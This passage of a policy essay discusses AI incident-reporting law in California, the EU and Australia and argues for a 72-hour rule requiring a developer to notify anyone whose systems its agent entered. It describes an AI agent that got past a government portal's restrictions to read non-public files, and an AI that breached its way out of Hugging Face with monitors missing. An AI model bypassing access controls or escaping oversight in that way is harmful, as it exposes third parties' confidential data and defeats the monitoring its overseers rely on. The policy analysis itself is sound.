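OpenAI has asked California to go further and require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation, Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports. The monitoring would look for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Medicare breach would probably qualify, since the agent got past the portal's restrictions and read non-public files. The proposal is a good idea, although it would burden OpenAI's competitors more than OpenAI, which had already begun to introduce such monitoring when it made the proposal in August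 2026.

### Whether a report reaches other victims

A developer can satisfy the law by reporting an incident to a regulator, even if no one else who is exposed learns of it. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services may pass them to other parts of government, and from 2027 it will publish anonymised annual summaries, but these will come too late to help a company whose server an agent is attacking. The AI Office also has to protect confidential information, and neither Article 55 nor SB 53 requires the developer to warn other organisations whose systems its agents may have reached.

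In the Medicare case, this could have mattered to at least three other bodies that TechRadar names as possibly affected: the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the Victorian health department and a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales. Each would have needed to know which addresses the agent used and when, so that it could search its own logs before deleting them. Such warnings currently depend on the developer's goodwill or on voluntary sharing groups.

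### How strict the rules should be

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) argues for legally enforceable standards because the companies with the strongest commercial reason to move quickly now set most of their own rules. The Medicare timeline supports this. OpenAI knew about the breach for a month before it told anyone in Australia, and its policy puts cases that affect third parties on a "Slow Track" for publication. A good reason to delay publication, such as an unfixed vulnerability, is also a reason to tell the victim sooner.

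On November 10, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach and announced that it would make companies immediately report models that go rogue, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. How strict the requirement will be isn't settled. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) points out that the recommendation itself is only to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting.

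The Australian government also plans a regulator with the power to impose significant penalties, and is considering a new criminal offence. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) says the offence would apply to a company whose model causes harm that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. If it becomes law, courts will have to decide what counts as reasonable, and could well use the voluntary frameworks as evidence. Legislation is due in 2027, so Australia has no such deadline yet either.

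Critics of stricter rules have some good arguments. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the AI Act already overregulates high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only gave Brussels more time. That objection is stronger against detailed duties for every recruitment tool than against a reporting rule for a few large developers. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that self-serving hype about the Hugging Face breach leads regulators towards the wrong fixes. Several failures behind that breach were indeed ordinary, such as missing monitors and an alert that staff misjudged, and companies can fix those without a new theory of rogue AI.

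A broad reporting rule could also give a regulator too many trivial cases to handle. If a law required a report for each instance of "misaligned behaviour", OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents could alone produce six or seven reports a day, some of them caused by staff testing the monitor. Companies might also look less carefully so that they have fewer cases to report.

A narrow rule would avoid most of these problems. If a developer learns that its agent has accessed someone else's system without permission, it should have to tell the owner within 72 hours, however small the damage seems. The developer often can't judge the damage from its own logs, and the owner needs time to search the logs of the affected system. In the Medicare case, Services Australia would have heard by August 14 instead of September 10. The rule should also require developers to monitor any test that can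 reach outside systems, because otherwise it would reward them for not looking.

Governments and companies would also need somewhere to receive these warnings. A 72-hour deadline achieves little if the warning arrives among hoaxes in an inbox that staff check once a day. A national incident response team could run a staffed contact point that verifies the sender and finds the right person at the affected organisation. This would help even before any new law, since OpenAI was trying to report the breach when its email went unread.
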